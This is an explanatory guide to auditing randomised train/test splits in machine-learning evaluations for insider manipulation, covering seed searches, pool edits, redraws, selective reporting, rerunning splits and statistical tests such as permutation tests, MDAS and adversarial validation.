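# Auditing randomised evaluation splits for insider manipulation

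## What a random split guarantees and where an insider can interfere

A random split divides a dataset by chance. In machine learning, the parts are usually a training set, which a model learns from, and a test set, which its developer or an outside examiner uses to measure it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces all benchmarking to this split, in which developers may use the training set however they like and their models compete on the test set. Evaluators also draw holdouts by chance, keeping that data from the developer so that a model faces items it has not seen. Auditors do the same to draw audit samples, the items or evaluations they inspect.

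Somebody has to run each of these draws. An insider is a person or organisation with control over a draw, its inputs or the reporting of its result. With that control, an insider may be able to choose the outcome while everyone else believes it is random.

### What chance provides

A random test set represents its pool (the full list of items open to the draw) on average. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 test questions, 300 of them hard, and an evaluator draws 200 so that every possible set of 200 is equally likely. Each question has a one in five chance of selection, and the test set contains 60 hard questions on average, the same 30 per cent as the pool. If a model answers 90 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the hard ones correctly, it scores 75 per cent on the whole pool and averages 75 per cent over all possible test sets.

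A single random draw can still produce an unrepresentative test set. About 95 draws in 100 contain between 49 and 71 hard questions, and the same model's score falls from roughly 78 to 72 per cent across that range. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns for this reason that a score from one split may depend as much on luck as on the model. The problem is worst with small test sets, for which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, list high sensitivity to the split as the typical weakness.

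A random split also reduces how much readers have to trust the developer. If a developer picks 200 questions by hand, readers have to trust its judgement and motives. If the questions are drawn at random, nobody has chosen them to get a desired result, and readers only have to trust that the draw took place as described. That is still a lot to ask when the developer has a stake in the result and runs the draw alone. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that outsiders who receive a sample from the holder of a private dataset cannot tell whether it is random or was picked to hide flaws.

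A random split also doesn't guarantee that the pool suits the purpose of the evaluation. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. Dividing the segments at random puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets, so the score measures performance on people the model was trained on. Even though the split is properly random, the score is little evidence of how the model would perform on a hospital's next patient.

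### Seeds, generators and p-values

In practice, a program makes the draw with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone who has the seed can compute the entire sequence, as Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) note in *One RNG to Rule Them All*. For the pool of 1,000 questions, the program might number them, shuffle the numbers using seed 42, and take the first 200. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls the number that governs the split the "data seed", as distinct from the model seed, and observes that a fixed data seed returns the same subsets each time.

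The only randomness in such a draw therefore comes from the choice of seed. The list, its order, the program and the seed together determine the result. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) concludes that, for model training with privacy guarantees, the seed itself must be chosen at random. Someone who picks their own seed is choosing among test sets, even if they do not know which one they will get.

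Suppose the published test set contains 45 hard questions, 15 fewer than expected. This raises the model's expected score from 75 to 78.75 per cent. To judge whether the shortfall is unusual, an auditor first assumes that the evaluator followed the stated random procedure exactly. This assumption is called the chance hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, the probability of drawing 45 or fewer hard questions is 0.0055, or about one draw in 180.

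The p-value is how often an honest draw would produce a test set at least as unusual as this one, not the probability that this draw was honest. An evaluator who makes several hundred honest draws should expect to see a few such test sets.

### Before the draw

An insider who controls the pool can bias the split without interfering with the draw. If somebody quietly removes 100 of the 300 hard questions from the pool, 900 questions remain, and a fair random draw of 200 will contain about 44 hard ones on average. That is slightly better for the developer than the one-in-180 result above, and no statistical test of the draw against the shortened list will find anything wrong. The insider needs permission to edit the dataset, or the script that filters it, before the draw. The removal may leave behind an earlier version of the file, a gap in the item numbers, or a filter rule that nobody can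 justify by the quality of the questions. Karamuk and colleagues accept that their own protocol for checking draws has the same limit, because sampling can show the quality of the items on the list but not that the list is complete.

The order of the pool matters too, because a generator picks positions, not questions. A given seed and program always select the same positions, say 7, 12, 31 and so on. An insider who knows the seed beforehand can work out those 200 positions and put easy questions there. This is plausible, because teams reuse the same seed out of habit, and Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a widely used software library, sets its default seed to a fixed piece of text. An insider can also try many orders and keep a favourable one. Karamuk and colleagues describe this for draws computed from a fingerprint of the list, where changing the order or adding one dummy item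 produces a new draw.

To manipulate the split by reordering the list, an insider needs write access to it and knowledge of how the program will read it, but not control over the seed. This is hard for an auditor to detect because a rerun with the recorded list and seed reproduces the published test set exactly. Any evidence will be in the list: an order that follows no date, identifier or other plain rule, an item without a purpose, or a file that someone re-saved shortly before the draw.

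### At the draw

Choosing the seed is the kind of interference that requires the least access. Anyone who can run the splitting script in private can do a seed search, which means drawing many splits, looking at each test set or the model's score on it, and publishing the split they prefer. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* describes the related practice of "seed hacking", in which a researcher reports the few seeds that happen to make a new method look good and so gives a false impression of improvement. The published split may show no sign of the search, because rerunning the script with the chosen seed reproduces it exactly, as it would with any seed. The search tends to leave traces elsewhere, such as a notebook with a loop over seeds, a folder of discarded splits, or computing logs with far more evaluation runs than the developer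 reported.

The insider may instead tamper with the random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish attacks on the source of the seed, on a library the machine learning framework depends on, and on the framework itself. Attacks on the framework are more powerful but harder to conceal. All three require control over the software or operating system on the machine that makes the draw. Ordinary quality checks offer little protection. Prabhu and colleagues know of no framework in their survey that runs its generators through a full set of statistical tests, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) presents an altered generator that standard tests hardly detect. A changed program file is easier to find, because its hash differs from that of the public release and a clean installation given the same seed selects different questions. Tampering with the generator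 also takes more work than choosing a favourable seed, so an insider who is free to pick the seed has little reason to do it.

### After the draw

An insider who has seen the result of a draw can declare it void and draw again. This is possible if the insider has authority over which draw counts, or if nobody else saw the first one. The insider can nearly always find an excuse, such as a crash or a wrong file. Karamuk and colleagues work through a version in which the selection appears publicly but the data holder sees it before the auditor does. The holder abandons an unfavourable draw, blames a server that did not answer, and starts again under a new name. Some servers in their trials did fail to register a submission, which makes the excuse believable. An abandoned draw can leave behind its test set on a disk, scores computed on that set, and messages about why the draw was rejected.

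Changing individual items is more targeted than searching for a favourable seed. In the running example, an insider who swaps 15 of the 60 hard questions for easy ones raises the expected score to 78.75 per cent, the same as a lucky draw with 45 hard questions. Removing the 15 without replacement leaves 185 questions and an expected score of 77.8 per cent. The insider needs write access to the test set or to the list of exclusions, and gains most if they can also see the model's answer to each question. Unlike a seed search, these changes leave a published set that doesn't match the one the seed produces. If the original pool and the seed survive, rerunning the split identifies the 15 missing questions.

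Selective reporting requires only control over what the developer publishes, not access to the data. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for testing methods on measurements over time, demonstrates this by making a worthless method look good on twenty hand-picked datasets. It adds that an outsider can hardly ever know whether a researcher settled on a subset before seeing the results. Developers can also leave out whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta had tested privately on a public leaderboard before launching its Llama 4 model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged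 a little bit". The published scores would have misled even if the test sets had been drawn perfectly at random. Evidence of such selection usually lies with third parties, such as the operator of a leaderboard, or in the developer's own record of evaluation runs.

### Contamination, honest error and declared designs

Contamination means that a model has trained on the items that later test it, or on close copies of them. This raises the model's score even if the split is entirely random. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, planted copies of test rows in the training data of about 2,000 datasets and found that the effect depends heavily on how well a model memorises. With 10 per cent duplication, the standardised effect was 0.37 for a simple probabilistic classifier and 1.11 for an unrestricted decision tree. An auditor looks for contamination in the training data and in the model's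 behaviour, because the log of the draw does not show it.

People worried about contamination in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, rather than about a random draw of problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's side cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material and called the holdout an extra safeguard. The holdout protects against training on the answers, but it also adds a selection step, since somebody has to decide which problems go into it.

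Baygin and colleagues state that optimistic results do not require misconduct, and they list ordinary causes: choosing input variables on the full data before splitting, letting related records fall on both sides of the split, or consulting the same test set repeatedly during development. Such mistakes are common. Roth cites a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. An auditor who finds an inflated score should therefore expect honest error more often than manipulation.

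Legitimate corrections can also look like tampering. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes smaller irregularities. One model was tested on a random sample of 100 problems because its connection kept failing, and another had 21 of 290 answers marked wrong after repeated technical failures. An insider's tampering could also leave removed items, a changed subset and unexplained zeros. Here Epoch AI published a reason for each. Those reasons alone would be weaker evidence, because an insider could write them too, but the old version also remains available for comparison and Epoch AI announced the review before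 it published the corrected scores.

Some evaluators deliberately stratify the split, drawing separately within groups, for example 60 from the 300 hard questions and 140 from the 700 easy ones. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* recommends this where one class is rare and an unlucky split would distort its share. A stratified test set contains exactly 60 hard questions every time. Under simple random drawing that happens in about 7 per cent of draws, and five such splits in a row would have a probability below two in a million. The auditor's chance hypothesis therefore has to describe the procedure the evaluator announced, because an auditor who wrongly assumes simple random drawing will mistake careful stratification for manipulation.

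Other designs leave still less to chance. *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how cells respond to interventions, holds out cell lines far from the training data and compares the results with those from random holdouts of the same size. Roth assigned each dataset in the study to one of two halves using a fixed calculation on its name and source, which anyone can repeat. These choices can be criticised on scientific grounds, but they are not manipulation if the evaluator declares them and keeps to them. A design first described after the scores are known deserves more suspicion.

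### The three questions of an audit

An audit has to keep three questions apart:

1. Was the draw random in the way the stated procedure says?
2. If not, did someone make it non-random on purpose?
3. Who did it?

To establish whether the draw was random, an audit has to cover every step from the pool to the published test set. In a seed search, an insider runs the draw with many seeds and publishes the result they prefer. Each draw follows the algorithm correctly, so checking only the final run would miss the selection. Selective reporting needs a separate finding, because it can mislead even when the draw was random.

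Showing that someone biased a split on purpose requires evidence beyond the p-value. A script that sorts questions from easy to hard and, because of a programming mistake, never shuffles them will return 200 easy questions. The p-value is practically zero, even though nobody intended the result. The US rules on research misconduct offer useful terms for describing intent, although they govern institutions with public health funding and not AI developers as such. According to ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), institutions must apply the revised rule to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. The National Law Review reports that a finding requires an intentional, knowing or reckless act. Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, knowingly means being aware of it, and recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification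 or plagiarism. Recklessness is likely to matter for evaluation splits, because a team may know that redrawing until a split "looks reasonable" favours its own model and keep doing it.

An auditor can narrow down the suspects largely by checking who had access. If someone removed the hard questions from the pool before the draw, the suspects are the people who could edit the dataset. If someone tried many seeds and picked one for the split it produced, the suspects are everyone who could run the script. A shared account may extend the list to a whole department. To identify the person responsible, the auditor needs evidence beyond access, such as a login record, a message or a witness.

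## Securing the records and running the split again

An auditor copies the records of the draw before computing any probability. Most of these records are on machines that the developer controls, and ordinary work destroys them. A new dataset release overwrites the old file, and logging services delete old entries on a schedule. The auditor can then use the copied records to run the split again and compare the result with the published test set.

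### What to secure

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The pool as it stood at the draw, in its original order | Which questions the program could select, and from which positions |
| The seed, and the place where someone first wrote it down | Whether the seed yields the published split, and whether it existed before the draw |
| The generator, library versions, operating system and hardware | Whether a different version explains a failed rerun |
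| The revision of the splitting code, with its settings | Whether the script sorts, filters or stratifies the pool |
| Exclusions, each with a date, a reason and a name | Whether anyone removed questions after seeing the draw or the scores |
| Access logs for the data, the code and the machine | Who could have interfered, and when |
| The log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the published split was the only one |
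| The published test set, its answer key and the model's answers | Whether the questions and the score match the rerun |

For each file, the auditor computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and records who supplied the copy and when. Copies from outsiders are stronger evidence. The date on a code revision comes from its author's computer, where the author can set it to anything, but a hosting service keeps its own record of when the revision arrived.

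In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) published a nearly complete record. Their archive has a list of hashes and contains their code, their models' saved predictions and 147 timestamped amendments to their plan. Their results also show why the answer key belongs on the list. When they replaced one answer key with its official revision and kept the predictions the same, a clear difference between two models on one measure shrank to a practical tie.

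Exclusions need the same care, because each one changes the pool. A good record will include exceptions. *RINI* (2026) describes how a list of 38 candidate topics lost 11 that lacked supporting evidence and gained five that had passed every review, and it records 124 checks that the researchers waived. An auditor can question each waiver, which would be impossible if the record gave only the final count of 32 topics.

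The log of runs is the most important record for detecting a seed search, and also the easiest for a developer to remove entries from. The auditor should compare it with records the team does not control, such as the cloud provider's bills or the number of requests that reached the model.

### Running the split again

Take the running example, with a pool of 1,000 questions, seed 42 and a published test set of 200. The rerun goes as follows:

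1. Restore the pool file in its original order and check its length and hash.
2. Install the recorded library versions on a clean machine, from the public source and not from the developer's copy.
3. Start the program afresh, set the seed to 42 and run the recorded revision of the script once.
4. Save the identifiers of the 200 selected questions.
5. List every question that appears in only one of the two test sets. For the questions in both, compare the text and the answer as well.
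6. Repeat the run on the developer's own installation. If it selects different questions from the clean one, look for altered software.

The fresh start in step 3 matters because every call to a generator uses up some of its numbers. Under the *Compatibility policy* of NumPy, the numerical library behind much scientific software in Python, users can expect the same numbers only if they repeat the same sequence of calls on the same build, environment and machine. Even drawing five numbers one at a time may give different values from drawing five at once.

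Some splits cannot be reproduced. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) warns that if a programmer never sets a seed, a splitting function may divide the data differently on each run. The saved list of questions is then the only record of the draw. If the programmer did set a seed but nobody wrote it down, the auditor may be able to recover it. Many programs accept only 32-bit seeds, and a computer can try all 4.3 billion or so. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), such a search found the right seed for each of 50 AI-generated images.

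The auditor can decide where to look next by counting the questions that the rerun shares with the published set. Two unrelated draws of 200 from the same 1,000 questions share 40 on average, and between 30 and 50 about 96% of the time. If the rerun shares about 40 questions with the published set, it made a different draw, probably because of a wrong seed, order or version. If it shares 185, it reproduced the original draw and somebody changed 15 questions afterwards. The auditor then checks whether the list of exclusions gives a dated reason for each of the 15.

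A developer's report that the project's automated checks all pass is weak reassurance. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) made small deliberate changes to real research projects, such as raising a seed by one or switching off stratification, and then ran each project's existing checks. The checks caught two of the 23 changes that made a real difference. Both involved library versions, so no check caught a changed seed or split. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to compare the questions one by one.

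### What a match proves

If all 200 questions match, the auditor can conclude that this seed, applied to this list by this program, produces this test set. An exact match would not happen by coincidence, because there are more than 10^215 ways to choose 200 questions from 1,000, and a program with 32-bit seeds can produce at most 4.3 billion of them.

The match does not show why someone chose the seed. An insider who tries seeds 1 to 180 can expect to find one that gives a test set with 45 or fewer hard questions, probably within seconds, and a rerun with that seed will reproduce the split exactly. An insider could also have reordered the list to suit a known seed, and a match rules this out only if the auditor has the order from an independent copy.

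A result can be reproducible and still be unusual for its split, as a published case shows. A 2019 paper on machine learning in political research described a model for recognising tweets about an agency's moral reputation. The study used 200 labelled tweets, 60 of them set aside as a test set using seed 41616. The model's precision, the share of flagged tweets that really were about moral reputation, was 86.7 per cent. De Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, reproduced the results with the original data and code, then repeated the analysis with seeds 1 to 1,000. Precision ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, with a median of 69, and only six runs equalled or beat the published figure.

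This does not show that the paper's authors searched for a favourable seed. De Vos and Verberne blame the small dataset, and a researcher can get a lucky split on a single draw. But the exact rerun alone would not have revealed a problem with the published figure.

An insider can gain more from choosing the seed when the dataset is small. Roth measured the gain in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The gain shrank as datasets grew and had practically vanished at 5,000 rows. For a very large benchmark, the auditor's time is therefore better spent on exclusions and the answer key.

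### Innocent causes of a mismatch

A rerun can fail even when nobody did anything wrong. The most common cause is a change in the order of the data. A database may return rows in a different order each time unless the query sorts them, and the same seed then selects different questions. Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. If someone deletes one duplicate from the pool of 1,000, every later question moves up a place and the program draws from 999 questions, which can change much of the selection.

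Software updates cause mismatches too. In 2019, the R Project changed the default method for random sampling in R, a widely used statistical language, because the old one was noticeably uneven on large populations (R Project, 2019). The same seed then selected different items. Martin (2019) explains in *Change in normal random numbers between R 3.5.3 and R 3.6.0* that the change also shifted any random numbers a script drew after its first call to the sampling function. An auditor can set R to use the old method.

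NumPy's developers had a stricter rule. For a decade, according to *NEP 19* (Kern, 2018), they had committed to keeping the random numbers identical in every version. They have since relaxed that rule for the newer generators, whose default may change, but they leave the old generator as it is, including its faults. The machine learning library JAX made a similar break in version 0.5.0, in January 2025, according to its *Change log*. An earlier notice had warned that the same key (JAX's form of seed) would give different values. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPU and GPU.

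An auditor can test these explanations. If the developer blames an upgrade, the auditor installs the old version and runs the split again. An exact match confirms the explanation, since a wrong version would not select the same 200 questions by accident. For the same reason, the auditor can try dozens of versions and sort orders with little risk of a false match. If none of them reproduces the split, the cause may as easily be a lost record as tampering, so the auditor should report a failure to reproduce the draw.

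Sometimes the split matches but the score does not, which can also have an innocent explanation. *Run, Forest, Run?* (2020) gives the example of the Python library scikit-learn, which raised the default number of trees in its random forest models from 10 to 100. After that change, anyone who relied on the default would train a different model on the same data.

### What makes a seed credible

A seed is credible if nobody with a stake in the result could have chosen it for the split it produces. The best seed comes from a public value that did not yet exist when the developer fixed the pool, such as the output of a randomness beacon at an announced time. The developer must also decide in advance how the program will turn that value into a seed. Otherwise an insider can wait for the value and then pick a conversion that produces the split they want.

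Someone other than the developer can also issue the seed. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) describes a server that creates and stores seeds whenever a researcher registers a new experiment name, and hands out the data already split. If an outsider runs such a server, the researcher cannot choose the seed directly, but a researcher who dislikes one split can still register another name and get a new split. The auditor therefore needs the server's full list of registered names.

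Many developers announce a number in advance. This helps only if an outsider can confirm when it was announced and the developer had not already tried the number on the same pool. In *RINI*, the sampling program orders the 32 topics with the fixed key 20260710, which looks like a date, and takes the first 30. The researchers settled the selection before they generated the proposals under study. They could have used the next day's date instead, but they had little to gain, because there are only 496 ways to leave out two of the 32 topics.

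A conventional seed is weaker evidence of an honest split than it looks. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses 17, 42, 101, 2024 and 31337, the last of which is old hacker slang for "elite". Readers are unlikely to suspect any of these, so an insider could also choose among such numbers with little risk of suspicion. If an insider tries 20 familiar-looking seeds on the pool of 1,000 questions, the most favourable test set will contain about 49 hard questions on average, which raises the model's expected score from 75 to nearly 78 per cent.

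Using a formula to set the seeds does not necessarily remove the choice either. *Advancing 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) divided the range of possible NumPy seeds by 60 and multiplied the result by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Anyone can reproduce these five seeds, but the paper gives no reason for choosing 60, and dividing by 59 would have produced five different ones.

A developer who has used a doubtful seed can partly fix the problem by reporting results from several seeds. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeats its main experiment on splits from seeds 7, 42 and 99. The largest difference between splits was 5.6 percentage points, in the share of predictions that changed class, and the central comparison between methods held on every split. If a result holds on seeds that the auditor chooses, the original seed matters little.

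### How machine learning software handles seeds

Prabhu and colleagues found that common frameworks differ in how they handle a missing seed. PyTorch normally gets unpredictable data from the operating system, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. JAX has no default and requires the user to supply a seed. One version of Keras draws a number between one and a billion, while TensorFlow Privacy, a library for training on sensitive data, uses the system time for some of its noise. A clock is a poor source because others can guess the time. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that someone who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, even if the clock counts microseconds. An auditor with a timestamped log could use the same search to recover a lost clock-based seed.

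The frameworks' own tests mostly check that a given seed always gives the same output and that the output matches what the algorithm should produce. Few check the statistical distribution of the numbers. PyTorch has a chi-squared test (explained below), but only for a module that none of its machine learning functions use.

Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks by target (seed source, supporting library or framework) and by how the attacker gets in. Some attackers exploit an existing weakness, such as a constant seed, while others tamper with software before the victim installs it. Their aims include poorer or unfair models, leaks of private data, backdoors and false certificates of robustness. The developer is the victim in nearly all of these cases, but in an evaluation audit the developer is usually the suspect and wants a better score.

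This difference limits what an auditor can expect from RNGGuard, the defensive tool that Prabhu and colleagues built. RNGGuard first scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces the insecure ones in memory while a program runs. In its static mode, it supplies a generator with a seed from the operating system whenever the program has not set one. In its dynamic mode, it also tests the numbers in batches of 100 and gives a warning if the p-value falls below 0.01. An untampered generator will also trigger this warning about once in a hundred tests. In a trial, RNGGuard detected a tampered function that set a model's starting weights from the wrong distribution.

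RNGGuard adds negligible running time to a split. Shuffling 1,000 items took 0.010 milliseconds without it, 0.017 in static mode and 0.506 in dynamic mode. It adds more time to training, where one pass through the data took 15 seconds without it, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. For training with added privacy noise, Prabhu and colleagues report 16.5 per cent extra time in static mode and 650 per cent in dynamic mode. However, their later timings imply an increase of more than 900 per cent in dynamic mode, from 55 seconds to 571. Testing only every tenth sequence, alongside the training, cut the 571 seconds to 108.

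Neither RNGGuard mode checks why a user chose a particular seed, and a developer who runs the draw alone can choose not to use the tool. It is useful to an honest team that is worried about tampered software.

### Why randomness tests miss a chosen seed

Standard tests look for patterns in a generator's output. The monobit test counts ones and zeros, which should be about equally common. The chi-squared test sorts the numbers into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of numbers below each value and the expected share.

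All three tests examine only the numbers, but a seed search selects on which questions are in the chosen positions. If the hard questions are scattered through the list, a seed that avoids them produces numbers as ordinary as those from any other seed. With a threshold of 0.01, about 99% of the favourable seeds will pass, the same proportion as among all seeds. An insider can also run the tests first and discard any seed that fails.

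The tests are more relevant when the auditor suspects that someone altered the generator, but even then a pass is only weak evidence that nobody did. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* reports that the tests reliably caught its subtlest alterations only on samples of more than 100,000 bits, although their official minimum is 100. Shuffling 1,000 questions uses roughly 32,000 bits if each random number is 32 bits long, so the auditor has to generate a much longer sequence from the same installation. Altered code may also act only on certain occasions. In the Hot Lotto fraud, an insider made an American lottery's numbers predictable on a few dates a year.

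A failed test does not prove tampering either. In the same experiments, Python's default generator, unaltered, failed most of the tests. To detect a seed that someone picked for its result, an auditor has to examine the questions the draw selected, for instance by counting the hard ones.

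## Testing a single split against chance

An auditor can get a p-value for a published split from a permutation test. The auditor redraws the split thousands of times by the stated procedure and checks where the published split falls among the redraws.

### How the test works

Branson (2018), in *Is My Matched Dataset As-If Randomized, More, or Less?*, sets out the test for a related problem: whether two groups in an observational study could pass as randomly assigned. Applied to a test set, it has five steps:

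1. Write down the procedure the evaluator announced, including any groups drawn separately.
2. Choose a statistic, meaning a single number that the auditor can compute for any split.
3. Redraw the test set from the original pool by the announced procedure, thousands of times.
4. Compute the statistic for every redraw.
5. Count the redraws whose statistic is at least as extreme as that of the published split. If b of m redraws qualify, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

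Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions, 300 of them hard, and the published test set of 200 contains 44 hard questions instead of the expected 60. The statistic is the number of hard questions in the test set. If the auditor redraws the test set 9,999 times, about 32 of the redraws will contain 44 or fewer hard questions, so the p-value will be close to 33/10,000, or 0.0033.

For a simple count, the auditor can also calculate the probability with a formula. The number of hard questions in an honest draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Its standard deviation here is the square root of 200 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 800/999, or about 5.8, so 44 is about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. The exact probability of 44 or fewer is 0.0032, or about one honest draw in 310. The bell-curve approximation gives 0.004. The auditor has to redraw the split when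 the statistic or procedure is too complicated for a formula.

The added ones in (b + 1)/(m + 1) count the published split itself as one of the possible draws. Without them, an auditor who makes only 999 redraws would get a p-value of exactly zero about 4 per cent of the time in this example, because none of the redraws would reach 44. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that researchers who test 30,000 genes with 1,000 redraws each will get around 30 zeros even if no gene has any effect, and that no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. The number of redraws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 redraws, it can't fall below 0.001.

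The test needs no assumptions about the pool, which can be lopsided or full of near-duplicates. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, explain why with an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman tasted eight cups of tea and had to pick out the four in which the milk was poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, and Fisher had randomised their order, so her chance of guessing all four correctly was 1 in 70 even if she had a favourite pattern. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the name "randomisation test" for tests that rely on a physical draw like this one, and add that the redraws must follow the same scheme as the original draw.

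### A statistic aimed at the motive

A shortage of hard questions raises the developer's score, so the auditor can count the hard questions and test only for a shortage. Without a reason to expect a shortage rather than a surplus, the auditor would also have to include draws with 76 or more hard questions in the p-value, which would rise from 0.0032 to 0.0074.

The count is valid only if the difficulty labels are independent of the draw. Suppose the team labels the whole pool, makes an honest draw, and then reviews only the 200 selected questions, relabelling some hard ones as easy. The test set will appear to have too few hard questions even though the draw was honest. The auditor should use labels made before the draw, or have someone relabel all 1,000 questions without knowing which ones are in the test set.

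Counting hard questions also misses an insider who selects on something else. Someone who can see the model's answers could keep exactly 60 hard questions but favour the ones the model gets right. To catch this, the auditor can run the model on the whole pool and compare its score on the test set with its scores on the redraws. If the model trained on the other 800 questions, it will do better on those even if the split was fair, so the auditor needs a similar model that trained on none of the 1,000.

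The score is a noisy statistic, though. A model that answers 75 per cent of the pool correctly gets 150 of 200 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. If an insider's selection raises this to 158, or 79 per cent, the p-value is still about 0.09. A test set with 44 hard questions gives the same expected score of 79 per cent, but an auditor who counts the hard questions gets a p-value of 0.0032.

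### The Mahalanobis distance and MDAS

An auditor with no particular suspicion can compare many features at once, such as the length, subject, source and age of each question. The Mahalanobis distance combines the differences between two groups' averages into one number. It measures each difference relative to how much that feature normally varies. It also accounts for correlations between features, so including a question's length in both words and characters doesn't count the same difference twice.

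Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *MDAS*, use this distance to test data splits. For every training item, they compute the squared distance from the average of the test set, and for every test item the squared distance from the average of the training set. They average the distances within each part and then take the mean of the two results. For large samples, their score Λ is approximately

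Λ ≈ D² + ½[tr(S⁻¹S₁) + tr(S⁻¹S₂)]

D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices of the training and test sets, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. S is the pooled covariance matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second depends on the covariance matrices. If S₁ and S₂ are equal, the second term is the number of features.

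To get a p-value, Ghosh and colleagues merge the two parts, split the data at random many times in the same proportion, and count how often Λ is at least as large as in the original split. They report four random splits of two public datasets:

| Dataset | Seed | Λ | Rejection threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (4,177 shellfish) | 3 | 3.912 | 4.768 | 0.27 |
| Abalone | 20 | 4.825 | 4.772 | 0.005 |
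| Diamonds (53,940 stones) | 2 | 2.911 | 3.324 | 0.845 |
| Diamonds | 1 | 3.331 | 3.319 | 0.025 |

The test rejected two of these splits, although both came from ordinary random draws. Ghosh and colleagues want to identify splits that give a misleading picture of a model, and for that purpose it makes sense to reject an unlucky draw. At a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects about one honest split in 20.

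The test also accepts some splits that are not random. Ghosh and colleagues tried it on three algorithms that choose a test set by a fixed rule. It rejected CADEX and DUPLEX but accepted SPlit, which picks items so that the test set mirrors the whole dataset as closely as possible. The test rejects a split only when Λ is large, so a test set that someone carefully matched to the whole dataset will pass.

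The formula makes MDAS weak at detecting differences in spread. In a half-and-half split, S is the average of S₁ and S₂, so the second term stays the same whatever the two spreads are. In a split of 80 per cent training and 20 per cent test data, Λ falls when the test set is less varied than the training set. An insider can therefore make rejection less likely by removing the strangest items from the test set while leaving its averages unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues add that the covariance estimates become unstable with many features, and that they have not yet extended the method to categorical features such as a question's subject.

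### Adversarial validation

Adversarial validation tests a split by training a classifier to tell training items from test items. In the method described in FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one*, the analyst labels every item by the part it came from, mixes the two parts, trains a classifier on some of the mixture and measures its AUC on the rest. If the split was random, the classifier will do no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. On data from a competition run by the bank Santander, FastML obtained 0.498 with logistic regression and 0.501 and 0.4995 with two random forests.

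An AUC of 0.53, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how far the AUCs of honest splits vary from 0.5. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, solve this by shuffling the labels many times, retraining the classifier after each shuffle, and comparing its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on the shuffled ones. The retraining is essential because a flexible classifier finds patterns in pure noise. Their example uses 1,003 defendants whom a court had assigned to nine judges' calendars. A conventional test based on a model with 206 coefficients gave false alarms for about 35 per cent of shuffled assignments, instead of the intended 5 per cent. For one calendar, the conventional test gave a p-value of 0.007, while the permutation test gave 0.241.

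A classifier can also find differences in how features combine. A test set might have the right number of hard questions and of long questions but almost none that are both, and separate checks of difficulty and length would miss this. When Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov reanalysed a study of bombing in Chechnya, their test clearly rejected random assignment, even though the study's two groups of villages matched well on almost every individual feature.

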